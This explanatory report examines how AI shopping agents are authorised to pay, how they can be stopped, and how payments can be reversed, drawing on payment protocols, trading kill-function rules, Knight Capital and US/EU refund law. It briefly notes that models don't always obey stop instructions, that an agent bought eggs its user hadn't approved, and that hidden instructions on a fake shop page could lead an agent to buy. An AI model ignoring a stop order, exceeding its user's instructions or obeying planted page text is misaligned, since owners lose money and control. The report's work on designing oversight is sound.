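The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and Stripe, uses a narrower permission, a payment token for one checkout. The company running the agent requests the token from the merchant's payment provider and states what the token may pay for. The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* sets one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum of $100 and an expiry time. Adyen, a payment provider that supports the protocol, requires all of these fields.

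OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the token as single-use and limited to the purchase the user approved. Revoking it is less urgent than under AP2, because a valid token can pay for only one cart. The sample request has no field for revoking the token, so an unused one would normally remain valid until it expires.

A single-use token can't enforce a monthly budget because the agent needs a new token for each order. The company running the agent would have to track the total. The token also has no quantity limit. If the agent fills a cart with fifty laptops and requests a token for €45,000, the payment provider will find that the amount, merchant and session all match the token.

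Providers may support only part of the protocol. Worldpay restricts it to guest card payments and doesn't offer 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for authenticating online payments. The lack of 3-D Secure could be a problem where strong customer authentication is required.

### The card networks

Visa's agent programme is called Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard's is called Agent Pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants distinguish genuine shopping agents from other automated traffic. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent concerns proof of what the user agreed to. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, sees Verifiable Intent and AP2 as complementary, with AP2 standardising how a user's consent is defined and communicated, and Verifiable Intent standardising how others can verify it as evidence. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International,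 Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that both networks are working with Ant International, a payments company, to make agent protocols work together. Checking that an agent is genuine wouldn't stop the laptop order, because the agent and the firm it acts for are both genuine.

American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the customer approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget. American Express then issues an identifier and a proof token, which the agent exchanges for a payment credential that replaces the card number at checkout, so the card issuer knows the limits before the agent buys anything. No merchant or agent was using the framework when American Express announced it.

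EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has proposed a way to enforce budgets that cover several purchases. Its draft framework introduces "Intent Services", a shared layer where merchants, card issuers and others could register and look up what a consumer has authorised. If both card providers in the earlier example consulted the same record, they could see each other's payments and refuse the third order. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that the parties to a card payment don't routinely exchange this information today.

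### Pre-funded wallets

With a pre-funded wallet, the limit is the money the user has put in. If the firm loads €5,000 and allows no overdraft or automatic top-up, an agent that can pay only from the wallet can't pay for fifty laptops, even if every signature is valid. If it placed ten separate orders of €4,500, it could pay for only the first. The user can also easily withdraw permission by moving the remaining balance out. But the money has to stay in the wallet until the agent needs it, and the agent could still pay the wrong seller. If the agent can order on account, it can also commit the firm to more than the wallet holds.

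A provider can combine a balance with other caps. Dakota, a payments company, documents limits on the amount and number of payments within a period, for each payee and for all payees together. The overall cap matters because an agent could stay within the limits for each payee and still schedule payments beyond its total allowance. Dakota counts a scheduled payment against the period in which it falls due. If the laptop agent had a monthly cap of €10,000 and had already scheduled €7,000 for November, it could schedule only €3,000 more for that month, even though none of the €7,000 had been paid yet.

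The table compares AP2 with the user absent, the Agentic Commerce Protocol's token, and a basic wallet without extra caps.

| | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Pre-funded wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount | The user signs a maximum that the agent has drafted | The company running the agent, for one checkout | The user, by loading money |
| Which merchants | Those listed in the mandate, if it has a list | One | Any that accept the wallet |
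| Expiry | Optional | Required | None while money remains |
| Who enforces the limits | The merchant for the goods; the credential provider and network for the payment | The merchant's payment provider | The wallet provider |
| How the user can withdraw permission | Through the agent's software, if it offers this | No field for this in the token request | By moving the balance out |
| When withdrawal takes effect | When the software deletes the mandate, or otherwise at expiry | At expiry, if the token is still unused | When the wallet provider has moved the money |

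### Published specifications, drafts and announcements

Developers can already build on AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which are published specifications, but neither is a finished standard from an independent body. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, whose members include many technology and payment companies. On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication and plans for payment specifications that draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists revocation and auditability among the work's aims. In September, the alliance's chief executive was still calling on the industry to establish open standards (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

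EMVCo's framework is a draft, and its public comment period ended on 30 September 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February and received around 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST is now looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people, and establishing who delegated authority to them. NIST official Ryan Galluzzo warned against "consent exhaustion", which could result if agents ask for approval too often.

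The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has received proposals for AI agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't imply IETF support. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would let an agent's access token specify when a person must oversee an action. A separate proposal, *AAP* (2026), would ensure that a revocation reaches all participating organisations within a set time limit, which AP2 doesn't guarantee.

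None of this work currently requires an agent to pause or get approval for each purchase. AP2 requires the user to consent to the limits, and the agent can then buy alone. A merchant may require the user's confirmation if it is unsure what the user wants, but it doesn't have to.

Yossif's draft comes closest to describing an approval threshold. Its hard limits work like caps, while its "escalating" limits return the decision to the user. He recommends that any solution support both, but he doesn't specify how. The payment limits defined in AP2 are hard, so an order for €4,600 under a €4,500 maximum fails, even if the manager would have approved the extra €100.

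### Purchases that are within the mandate but unwanted

Proof that a purchase fell within the mandate doesn't show that the user wanted it. Kaushik writes that fraud teams and regulators need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A purchase that leaves the firm with forty-five more laptops than it needs can still pass all three checks, because the signature is valid, the supplier is on the list, and €45,000 is below the €50,000 budget.

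Whether a quantity limit would have helped depends on how the mistake happened. If the manager signed a mandate for five and the agent ordered fifty, the supplier's check would catch the error. If the agent misread the request and wrote fifty into the draft mandate, the manager may have signed without noticing, and the check would confirm the wrong number. If an employee typed fifty in the original request, the agent did as instructed.

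The second case is the hardest for AP2, because the specification doesn't cover how an agent turns a request into a mandate. The documentation requires the agent to repeat its understanding to the user for approval, but reviewers often miss such errors. The firm could reduce the risk by having its purchasing system, instead of the agent, fill in the quantity from the original request.

AP2's documentation presents signed proof of intent as "directly addressing the risk of agent error or hallucination". Its security section makes the narrower and more convincing claim that the limits cap the worst-case loss even if the agent chooses badly, although with a €50,000 budget that loss is still €50,000.

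Vague instructions are another problem. American Express plans to protect cardholders against charges caused by agent errors, but ABC Money reports that customers may be unable to claim if they asked for something subjective, such as the "best" or a "really nice" product. A buyer who asks for "a really nice laptop under €900" can prove that the agent exceeded the price, but not that it chose a bad laptop. Spending limits protect much better against overspending than against buying the wrong item, yet in a survey that ABC Money cites, 60% of respondents worried that an agent might do the first and 58% that it might do the second.

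A signed mandate can also be used as evidence against the user. AP2's records are meant to be "non-repudiable", meaning the signer can't credibly deny having signed. If the firm disputes the laptop order, the supplier can produce the manager's signature on a €50,000 budget with no quantity limit. The firm's best evidence that it wanted five laptops may be the original request, which AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep.

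## How can an agent be paused or stopped, and what keeps running?

A firm can stop an agent by acting on the running task, the AI model, the agent's credentials, the payment account, or the orders already sent, but each of these leaves something running. Suppose the manager discovers the fifty laptops at 09:00. By then, the agent has also ordered monitors for €3,000 from a second supplier, who hasn't accepted the order yet. On Friday the firm's bank will send a €1,500 payment that the agent scheduled last week for a projector. A second copy of the agent is shopping for printers.

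| What the manager stops | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The running task | The agent's current search or purchase | The second copy, tasks due to start later, the monitor order, Friday's payment |
| The model | Planning by every agent that depends on it | Ordinary programs the agent has set up, the monitor order, Friday's payment |
| The agent's credentials | New orders and payments that need them | Purchases through other logins, the monitor order, probably Friday's payment |
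| The payment account | Payments from that account | Orders on credit, payments from other accounts |
| Orders already sent | Orders that suppliers agree to cancel | The agent, which may place the same order again |

Ending the task is usually the quickest way to stop an agent. Closing the window may not stop it, because many agents run on their provider's servers and can carry on after the user walks away, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs.

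Switching off the model also affects other agents that use it, including ones the firm wants to keep running, such as an agent that answers customers. It has no effect on software that works without the model, so if the agent has set up a subscription that delivers printer paper every Monday, the paper will keep coming.

Models don't always obey an instruction to stop, so a reliable stop should revoke the credentials an agent needs to buy things. Revoking a login shared by both copies of the agent stops both. If each copy has its own login, the manager can stop one and leave the other working, but to stop both she has to know that the second copy exists. Revocation takes effect only once the companies that accept the credentials stop honouring them, and AP2 doesn't guarantee that they will. Revocation also can't take back information the agent has already shared. If Robb had disconnected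 his Marketplace profile, Muse couldn't have sent any more messages from it, but the buyer would still have had his address.

Freezing the payment account stops payments, but the agent can still run up debts by ordering from suppliers that invoice later. If the firm pays rent and wages from the same account, those payments fail too, which is a good reason to give an agent its own card or account. A freeze would also block Friday's payment, which the firm may not want, since it has received the projector and owes the money.

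The monitor order is already with the supplier, so the manager has to ask the supplier to cancel it. She should revoke the login first, because if she cancels the order while the agent can still buy, the agent may find the monitors missing and order them again.

### Pausing and resuming

A paused agent may resume with an outdated plan. Suppose the firm pauses its agent on Thursday and an employee buys the printers on Friday. If the agent continues its old plan on Monday, the firm gets a second set. An agent should recheck the original request, the price and any recent purchases before it continues, and ask for new approval if anything has changed.

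The firm also has to decide what happens to orders that fell due during the pause. If the agent normally places a €200 order each day and is paused for five days, placing all the missed orders afterwards costs €1,000 at once, but skipping them may leave a shortage.

A pause can cause spending. If a household asks an agent to cancel a free trial by Friday but pauses it on Thursday, before it has cancelled, the trial may turn into a paid subscription. Users need to see which deadlines an agent is handling before they pause it.

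### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading, in which software decides details such as an order's timing, price or size, has the most developed rules on stopping. The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, which adds technical detail to MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets. Article 12, headed *Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on every trading venue it uses.

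The firm must be able to withdraw orders, including those from its traders and clients, as well as switch off an algorithm. An order to buy shares at a set price can wait on an exchange after the program that sent it has shut down, and still lead to a trade an hour later.

The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. If a faulty algorithm sent 300 of the firm's 10,000 open orders, the firm can then cancel only those 300. The trading software company CQG has an *Emergency Controls* page where users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, product or algorithm, and can limit the request to buy orders or sell orders. Users must confirm before the software cancels anything, which protects against cancelling the wrong orders but adds a step in an emergency.

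*Kill functionality* (2017), a Q&A from the EU's financial markets supervisor, ESMA, addresses whether firms must connect their systems so that a single button can cancel all orders in every type of asset. Article 12 doesn't mention a button, and ESMA's answer describes the required result, which is that the firm can immediately cancel any or all outstanding orders at any or all venues. A firm with several separate systems has to consider how long it would take to cancel orders in each of them.

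Intermediaries and exchanges can also cancel the orders. Under Article 21 of RTS 6, an intermediary that gives clients direct electronic access to a market under its own code must be able to monitor their orders and automatically block or cancel them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, known as RTS 7, requires exchanges to have a kill function too. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member requests it and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading.

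A trading firm can therefore still get its orders cancelled when its own computers fail. The laptop firm has no such backup under these rules. If a fault locks it out of its purchasing system, it has to call its suppliers, who may not answer.

The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. Once a trade has gone through, the firm normally has to sell what it bought at the market price, although RTS 7 lets an exchange cancel trades if the exchange's own systems malfunction. A supplier's acceptance of a purchase order is equivalent to execution. A web shop may accept an order within a second, so a purchasing agent may have few open orders to cancel. A kill function would be more useful for purchases if suppliers held orders open for, say, an hour.

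### Limits that apply before an order leaves

Because a kill function works only after someone has noticed a problem, regulators also require automatic limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. As described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent two kinds of order:

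- orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
- erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates.

A broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

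If purchasing agents had to meet the same standard, an order-size check could block the order for fifty laptops, and a duplicate check could block the second of ten identical orders. The firm-wide threshold would cover both copies of the agent.

The rule leaves the broker to choose appropriate thresholds. A broker can set them too high or, as Knight Capital did, set them properly but fail to connect them to the system that sends the orders.

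### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had prepared new software for it. The software ran on Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the customer had the full number of shares.

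The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded for an order, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. Knight's new software reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. When a technician installed the new software in late July 2012, he or she missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

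On 1 August the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Because the server no longer counted what it had filled, it kept sending orders after the customers' requests were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

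By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Stopping the router didn't remove these positions, and Knight lost over $460 million on them, an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 09:30. From 08:01 an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

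Senior employees noticed at the opening that an unusually large position was building up in one account. Knight had set a limit of $2 million for that account but hadn't linked it to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where a position came from.

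Knight then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and new customer orders began to activate Power Peg on those as well. According to the SEC, Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, the staff looked for the cause first. Disconnecting the router, which handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, would also have stopped customers' genuine orders.

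A program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have detected the fault without identifying its cause, since 212 orders went in and millions came out. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking both such a check and a firm-wide capital threshold that blocked orders automatically. One of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic stop, which shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

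An earlier accident had also given Knight a reason to review its controls. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly used test data for real trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

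### What a purchasing firm can take from this

The laptop firm can decide in advance who may cut off its agent and when. For example, it could tell the employee on duty to revoke the agent's login after three unexplained orders in ten minutes, and to look for the cause afterwards. A false alarm would usually delay a few purchases by several hours. That is much less disruptive than disconnecting a broker from the stock market, so the firm can stop its agent on weaker evidence. It should still test that the stop works and that it reaches every copy of the agent.

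The argument for making such a stop compulsory is weaker for purchases than for trading. Knight's error also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. A mistaken laptop order mostly harms the firm that placed it, but the harm could spread to others if many firms used the same agent. If a faulty update made a thousand agents order ten times too many laptops on the same night, other buyers might find none left, and suppliers would face a thousand disputes.

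### A compulsory stop for smart contracts

The EU also requires a stop function in some smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for instance by paying a supplier once data arrives. Article 36 of the Data Act requires a mechanism to end the continued execution of transactions, as well as functions that can reset the program or tell it to stop, in particular to avoid future accidental executions. If someone has to end a smart contract, it must be possible to archive its code and transaction data so that others can check what it did.

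These duties fall on the vendor of the application or, if there isn't one, on whoever deploys smart contracts for others as a business. That company must assess whether the program complies and issue a declaration that it does.

Article 36 covers only agreements to make data available, so it wouldn't apply to a program that buys laptops. It also doesn't cover AI agents as such. Recital 104 of the Act, reproduced by DATUREX (2023), a German data protection consultancy, excludes smart contracts that a company develops solely for internal use.

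The same recital explains that the requirement "implies mutual consent by the parties". Suppose a truck manufacturer sells vehicle data to an insurer, and a smart contract pays €100 for each day's data. Article 36 ensures that someone can stop the program, but the insurer isn't meant to do so alone. By contrast, a trading firm can use its kill function to withdraw orders that nobody has accepted yet without anyone's consent. The recital also leaves contract law unaffected, so if the insurer stopped the program alone, it might still owe €100 a day.

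### Why a stop function conflicts with unchangeable programs

Many smart contracts run on public blockchains, which are shared records kept by many independent computers. These blockchains are designed to prevent any one participant from changing a program or its records after publication, so two companies that don't trust each other can rely on the program to pay as agreed.

A developer can include a stop function before publishing the program, so that stopping it later doesn't require changing the code. But someone must hold the key to that function. If the insurer holds it, the insurer can halt payments whenever it regrets the deal, and so can anyone who steals the key. Requiring two of three key holders to approve a stop reduces this risk but makes an emergency stop slower. The parties to the contract would also have to trust the key holders, and avoiding that kind of trust was one reason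 to use a public blockchain.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 of the Data Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) shows that the proposal would also remove smart contract vendors from the list of those the Act covers. The Commission gave its reasons in a staff document, available from the Austrian parliament. The use of smart contracts for data sharing was still experimental, with no common standards. Industry complained that the Article's scope was unclear and might cover many other blockchain programs, as well as ordinary software that only automates access to data. Blockchain developers objected most strongly to the stop function, which they considered incompatible with public blockchains.

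There is little evidence for deleting Article 36. According to the staff document, there are no reliable estimates of the Article's costs or of the savings from removing it, and few organisations have practical experience with such contracts. That lack of experience also means there is little evidence that the Article prevents harm. Uncertainty about its scope is a good reason to amend it, but the Commission could have exempted programs that nobody controls and kept the stop function for those with an operator.

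Article 36 remains in force for now. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February. The package's AI rules, which postponed Article 14 of the AI Act, passed separately in June. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) describes the member states' plans for data protection, cookies and trade secrets but doesn't mention smart contracts.

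### Does stopping the software end its authority?

Suppliers may not know that the manager has revoked her agent's permission to buy. Whether a later order still binds the firm can depend on agency law, which governs when one person can act for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is an influential summary of the US rules. Under section 3.03, which appears in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, someone has "apparent authority" to act for another person when a third party reasonably believes they are authorised and that belief is traceable to what the other person indicated.

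Suppose a firm wrote to a supplier in January that its purchasing agent could order up to €50,000 of equipment a month. At 09:00 today a manager shuts the agent down but overlooks a second copy, which still has a working login. At 11:00 the second copy orders printers for €2,000. The supplier knows only about the January letter, so it can reasonably believe that the order is authorised. The firm's argument that it had withdrawn permission two hours earlier would be weak. If the firm had emailed the supplier at 09:05 to refuse any further orders from the agent, the supplier could no longer have reasonably relied on the letter.

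A supplier that never received such a letter may still be able to argue that the agent was authorised, for example because the firm has paid for twenty of the agent's orders without complaint. A shop that has never dealt with the firm has a weaker case.

Courts may not apply these rules directly to software, since the law usually treats a program as its user's tool and not as a legal agent. A court could instead treat the order for printers as a message from the firm itself. The supplier's argument would then be even simpler, because the order came through a valid login and nobody had told the supplier to expect a mistake. Under either approach, prompt notice to the supplier would help the firm more than a record that it had switched the agent off.

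The firm can notify a handful of regular suppliers in a few minutes, but a consumer whose agent may buy from any shop on the internet can't write to every shop that might receive an order. The consumer can still disconnect saved accounts and cards. Signed mandates make notice more important. Under AP2, a shop may receive an open mandate that is valid until Friday, and deleting the agent's copy on Wednesday doesn't notify the shop. The shop could argue that the signature and expiry date gave it good reason to believe the agent was still authorised. A notice to a shop should therefore identify the agent and any mandate it has already presented.

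## Can a payment be recalled or refunded?

Whether a firm can get its money back after stopping an agent depends heavily on how the agent paid. A card network can reverse a payment months later, but an instant transfer is usually final before anyone has read an alert about it. Many refund rights apply only to unauthorised payments, and someone who gave an agent access to an account may have authorised more than they meant to.

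### From authorisation to finality

Authorisation is the payer's consent to a payment. Acceptance is when a bank takes on the payer's order, which in US law usually means carrying it out. Settlement is the movement of money between the banks. A payment is final when the payer can no longer recall it.

Consent, settlement and any refund can be days apart. Someone who pays by card consents at the checkout and normally can't withdraw that consent. The banks settle a day or two later, and the payer may still recover the money through a chargeback, a reversal under the card network's rules. But in a euro instant transfer, the payee has the money within ten seconds of the order.

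The table shows the usual position in the EU for the first four methods. It leaves out payments the payer never authorised, which banks must normally refund under separate rules.

| Method | The payer can withdraw until | What remains afterwards | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The payer consents at the checkout | Refund from the seller, or a chargeback | The seller, or the banks under the network's rules | Often up to 120 days to file a chargeback, then weeks or months |
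| Direct debit | The end of the business day before the debit | A refund without giving reasons, for consumers | The payer's bank, which can't refuse a request made in time | Eight weeks to ask, ten business days for the bank to respond |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The bank receives the order, or the end of the business day before a scheduled payment | A recall request | Usually the payee | Up to 15 business days for an answer |
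| Instant transfer | The bank receives the order | A recall request | Usually the payee | Up to 15 business days for an answer |
| Blockchain payment | The network confirms it, within seconds or up to about an hour | A voluntary return | The recipient | No deadline |

Scheduled payments allow the most time to cancel. The firm can withdraw Friday's €1,500 payment for the projector until the end of Thursday. It could give itself time to object to every payment by having its agent schedule them two business days ahead, though some suppliers won't ship until they are paid. Banks in the euro area must also let customers set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per payment. A €5,000 bank limit would have blocked the payment for fifty laptops even if the agent ignored its own settings.

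A buyer who pays on a blockchain has no bank to complain to. Some agents pay in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The issuer can often freeze tokens, but mainly does so to counter theft or when authorities ask. A buyer who wants a chance to object can agree with the seller to lock the money in a smart contract until delivery.

### Consumer accounts in the United States

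Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments and payment apps, but not transfers from the laptop firm's business account. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, it also covers prepaid accounts. An AI wallet that holds money loaded in advance could qualify if its main purpose is to pay many different sellers, but one that only stores card details would not.

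A customer must report an error within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, according to Benton (2025) in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it credits the disputed amount to the account in the meantime. If the customer reports a payment as unauthorised, the bank has to prove that it was authorised. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the bank may not make the customer complain to the merchant first, even if a card network's rules would allow that.

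These rights protect people much better against thieves than against their own agents. Suppose a thief steals a debit card and spends $300 in the first two business days after the owner notices the theft, then another $900. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the owner loses at most $50 if they report the theft within those two days, and at most $500 if they report it after the thief has spent all $1,200. But if the owner gives the card to an agent that exceeds its instructions and wastes $1,200, the owner will probably bear the whole loss.

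Under the official commentary to Regulation E, customers who give another person access are fully liable for transfers that exceed that person's authority, until they notify the bank that the person is no longer authorised to make transfers. Someone whose agent misbehaves should therefore tell the bank as well as switch the agent off. The customer has a much stronger claim to a refund of any payment the agent makes after that notice.

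Customers can also stop a recurring payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. The bank may require written confirmation within 14 days of a phone call. If the amount varies, the customer must normally receive notice ten days ahead, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*. The right to stop payments covers only those that recur at substantially regular intervals. It would apply to a monthly subscription that an agent had taken out, but not to purchases the agent makes whenever a price drops.

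### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" that doesn't benefit the cardholder. CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* extends these liability rules to business cards, though a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to accept more liability.

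Apparent authority makes it hard to argue that an agent's purchase was unauthorised. A seller who receives valid card details from Fowler's agent can reasonably assume that he allowed the purchase. Fowler also received the eggs, so he would have trouble showing that he got no benefit. But that assumption is less reasonable if the seller can see the agent's limits. If a signed mandate permits five laptops and the seller charges for fifty, the seller can hardly claim that the agent appeared to have permission.

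A consumer can also dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. A consumer can dispute the charge if a shop confirms an order for five laptops and sends fifty, but if the agent ordered fifty and fifty arrived, the shop has delivered what it agreed to.

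*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, warns merchants that customers who simply regret a purchase may try to get their money back by disputing acceptance or delivery. When such a claim succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Merchants with too many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their payment processor. Large merchants may be able to shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

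### Business transfers in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs commercial transfers. A firm can cancel a payment order if its notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order. Once the bank has accepted the order, the firm normally needs the bank's agreement to cancel it. If the bank has already sent its own order to another bank, it must cancel that order too.

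Once the payee's bank has accepted the order, even the banks' agreement isn't always enough. Section 4A-211 then allows cancellation only if the payment was unauthorised or if the sender made one of these mistakes:

- it sent a duplicate order;
- it paid someone who was not entitled to the money;
- it paid more than the payee was entitled to receive.

An American firm's payment of $45,000 for a $4,500 invoice could fall under the last category. Payment for fifty laptops that a firm's agent ordered by mistake probably couldn't, because the supplier was entitled to the price of fifty. Section 4A-211 thus covers mistakes in paying but not in deciding what to buy.

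A firm can't easily claim that its agent's payment was unauthorised either. If the bank and the firm have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is generally bound even by an order it never authorised. But the bank must also comply with written instructions that restrict which orders it may accept. For example, if the firm had instructed its bank in writing to reject the agent's transfers above $5,000 and the bank accepted one for $45,000, the bank couldn't rely on having followed the security procedure.

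Regulation E covers consumers, and Article 4A typically covers wires and commercial payments, but DLA Piper's *Emerging issues under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E* (2025) reports that court action has made it less clear which one applies. A consumer whose agent sends a wire may therefore face a dispute over which law applies before anyone considers whether the agent had permission.

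### Refund rules in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers consumers and firms, but a firm can agree with its bank to drop several protections, including the rules on withdrawing payment orders. The laptop firm should check its bank contract before relying on these protections.

Article 73 requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank must prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. If the bank didn't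 require strong customer authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

Payers can also withdraw their consent to a series of payments, after which any further payment in the series is unauthorised. As under Regulation E, this gives an agent's user a reason to notify the bank immediately.

PSD2 also gives payers a refund right for some payments they authorised. Article 76 applies when the payee initiates the payment, as with a direct debit or many card payments. The payer has eight weeks to reclaim the money if the authorisation didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. Consumers don't have to meet these two conditions for euro direct debits, but businesses that pay under the separate direct debit scheme for companies have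 no refund right for authorised debits.

Article 76 could allow refunds for some unexpectedly large purchases by agents. Suppose a household usually spends €80 a week on groceries and gives its agent a limit of €500, and the shop charges €480. If the household's mandate counts as the authorisation, Article 76 could apply, because the mandate stated no exact amount and €480 is far above the usual bill. The shop would reply that the agent agreed to exactly €480 at the checkout. The outcome would depend on whether the mandate or the agent's agreement was the authorisation, and on whether a household that allowed €500 could reasonably be surprised by €480.

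PSD2's refund rules stay in place until the new Payment Services Regulation applies, probably in late 2028 or early 2029. The regulation's agreed text would require providers to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. That wouldn't help the laptop firm, since its supplier was genuine and nobody deceived the agent.

### Is a payment unauthorised if the agent disobeyed?

Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled. Someone who gives their credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows unless they had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank breached its own security procedures. Goodwin sees more legal risk in disputes between users and the company that provides the agent, because payment law doesn't resolve them. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what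 records exist.

One of Goodwin's examples is a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck a bag. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the agent's provider could answer that nobody mentioned a minimum connection time. Asking the user to approve the terms of every purchase would prevent many such disputes but, as Goodwin notes, would also make the product less attractive.

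The consumer's best argument against the bank starts from Regulation E, which defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone else initiated it without "actual authority". A consumer who asks an agent to buy five laptops hasn't actually authorised it to buy fifty. The commentary that makes customers liable was written for people, and its examples are a family member and a co-worker. The regulation also defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software.

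This last point doesn't help the consumer much. If the agent isn't a person, a court may conclude that the consumer made the transfer using a tool, so nobody else initiated it. If the court looks instead at the company behind the agent, that company is a person to whom the consumer gave access. Either way, the transfer would probably count as authorised. Goodwin's reading of Regulation E is therefore more convincing when a genuine agent makes a mistake.

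That argument is less convincing when a criminal takes control of the agent. According to the CFPB's FAQs, a transfer is unauthorised if a hacker breaks into someone's phone and pays with their mobile wallet, and a consumer who was tricked into sharing a login hasn't "furnished" access. By analogy, a hijacked agent's payment should also be unauthorised. A fake shop whose web page contains hidden instructions telling the agent to buy is a harder case, because the criminal never obtains the login and the agent uses access its user willingly gave it.

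Clemens reads Regulation E much as Goodwin does, so he wants the rule clarified. He fears that consumers would lose the dispute rights they have for other electronic payments, wherever the mistake occurred. In one of his examples, a retailer mistakenly lists a product at an inflated price, and an agent buys it without catching the error, which a person would have noticed.

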